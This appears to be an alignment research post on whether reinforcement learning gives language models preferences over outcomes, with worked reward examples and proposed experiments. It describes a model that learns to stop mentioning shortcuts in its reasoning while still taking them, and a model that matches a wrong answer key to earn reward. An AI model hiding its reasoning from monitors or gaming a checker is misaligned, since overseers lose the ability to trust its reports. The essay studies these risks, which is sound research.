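A length penalty helps Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and loses 0.1 for every thousand tokens. A correct solution of 2,000 tokens then scores 0.8, while one that goes in circles for 6,000 tokens scores 0.4. The penalty depends on the token history, but it plays the same role as the pennies in the fruit example.

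Even RLVR for correctness rewards different results for different requests. Suppose one user wants an essay cut to 200 words, another wants the same essay expanded to 2,000, and the model earns 1 point for meeting each request. A model that always prefers short essays earns only one point, while a model that prefers the requested length earns both. Training on such tasks therefore favors preferences over pairs of a request and a result, and discourages a fixed preference for one kind of result across conversations. Yudkowsky's argument could still apply within a long task, where some means, such as more computing power, might help with almost any request.

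### What the reference model leaves behind

A penalty for drifting from a reference model adds that model's log-probabilities to the utility that the ideal policy maximizes. The added term is a preference over token histories, even if the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose the reference model gives a short correct solution 50 percent of the time, a rambling correct one 30 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty is weak enough that the reward multiplies the odds of each correct solution against the wrong one by 16. The ideal policy then gives the short solution 62 percent of the time, the rambling one 37 percent and the wrong one about 1.5 percent.

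Wrong answers have nearly disappeared, but the two correct solutions are still in a ratio of five to three. A weaker penalty would make wrong answers rarer still without changing this ratio. Whenever two replies have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, however small the penalty is. The ideal result of this training therefore prefers correct answers and, among those, text that the reference model was likely to write.

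Real training only approximates the ideal policy. Without the penalty, the added term disappears, but a correctness reward still scores all correct solutions equally. The model's starting point and the details of training then determine which correct solutions it tends to write.

Byrnes also thinks that pursuing outcomes explains only part of current models' abilities. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an AI can do impressive things either because it imitates people who can do them, or because it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. The second kind of AI comes mainly from reinforcement learning and planning algorithms. The topics of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* include a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning concern with outcomes, that comes from RLVR and other training after the imitation stage.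 In *Foom & Doom 2*, he finds it implausible that the niceness of today's language models, especially those from before the shift to RLVR, is just a front. He expects the theoretical case for deception to apply much more to future systems.

A model can fit the premise and still care about things other than outcomes. A commenter on that essay told Byrnes that nobody he knows of argues that AIs can care only about the distant future. The commenter would call an agent's preferences consequentialist if consequences are the main factor in what it does. This weaker premise is more plausible but leaves more room for exceptions. For example, a model that mostly cares about finishing a task might still refuse to lie to finish it.

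### From the reward to what the model cares about

A reward can also depend on the wrong thing by accident. Suppose developers want a model to take fewer shortcuts, such as guessing an answer instead of working it out, but they penalize only the shortcuts that appear in its written reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts, even if it takes as many as before.

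The developers want the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the training signal penalizes text about shortcuts. So we can't assume that training rewards results just because developers care about them. If the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts but kept taking them, we also wouldn't know what it had come to care about. It might be hiding its shortcuts so that it can keep taking them, which would suggest a preference over outcomes. Or it might have no such aim, and training might just have made it less likely to write about shortcuts.

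The same uncertainty remains when the reward depends on exactly the right result. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The model doesn't have to want the reward, or know that it exists. Suppose three models all do well on the same mathematics problems in training. One cares about correct answers, another cares about matching the answer key, and the last has no preference about results but has learned methods that usually work. Two unusual problems would tell them apart:

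| Model | Ordinary problem | The model knows the key is wrong | The usual method fails, and the model knows one that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants correct answers | Correct | Correct | Switches method |
| Wants to match the key | Correct | Gives the key's wrong answer | Switches method |
| Repeats learned methods | Correct | Correct | Gives a wrong answer |

If training contains only ordinary problems, all three models earn the same reward, so the reward can't select among them. Adding the unusual problems would help, but where the answer key is wrong, training would reward the model that matches the key and penalize the one that prefers correct answers. With enough variety, relying on learned methods alone may also score poorly. This is a good reason to expect long and varied tasks to favor agents that track results, though these may be the results the checker can see.

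### Evidence for and against the premise

One useful experiment would separate an outcome from its usual signs. Suppose a model is repairing a program, and a faulty tool reports that all the tests have passed when the program still crashes. If the model notices the crash and keeps working, it seems to care about the repair, or at least about something beyond the message. If it regularly sees the crash, knows what it means and stops anyway, that would count against the premise that training gives it preferences over outcomes. The instructions shouldn't tell the model to double-check, since it might then keep working only to follow them.

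Researchers could also test for preferences over outcomes by blocking a model's usual route to a result. A model that has a preference for the result should try other routes, including ones it never used in training, and should stop once someone else has achieved the result. A model that follows learned steps may continue them even when they no longer serve a purpose. Failure to find a new route is only weak evidence against a preference, because the model may lack the ability. Researchers would first have to check that it can use the new route when asked.

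To test whether outcome-based training gives chat models preferences over outcomes, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks, rewarding one for results and the other for resembling good written solutions. They could then give both copies new tasks that require unfamiliar methods. If outcome-based training creates such preferences, the first copy should pursue results more persistently. If the two copies behaved alike, any preferences over outcomes would probably have come from pretraining. If the first copy pursued results only on problems with checkable answers, the effect would not extend to most conversations, which have no such answers.

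Such tests mostly concern results that a user has requested. A model's own preference should also affect its work when nobody has asked for the result. The evidence for such an effect is weak so far, since the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote no better when a win would fund an outcome they had ranked highly. That counts against a general drive to bring about preferred outcomes, but it doesn't rule out a strong preference for finishing whatever task the model has.

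Evidence from inside the network could help where behavior is ambiguous. Shah himself expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Researchers might find internal activity that tracks how good a predicted result is, and alter it. The premise would have strong support if the model then chose different actions, across many tasks and wordings, in order to reach different results. If only its descriptions of the results changed, the activity would be better evidence of how the model writes than of what it is trying to achieve.
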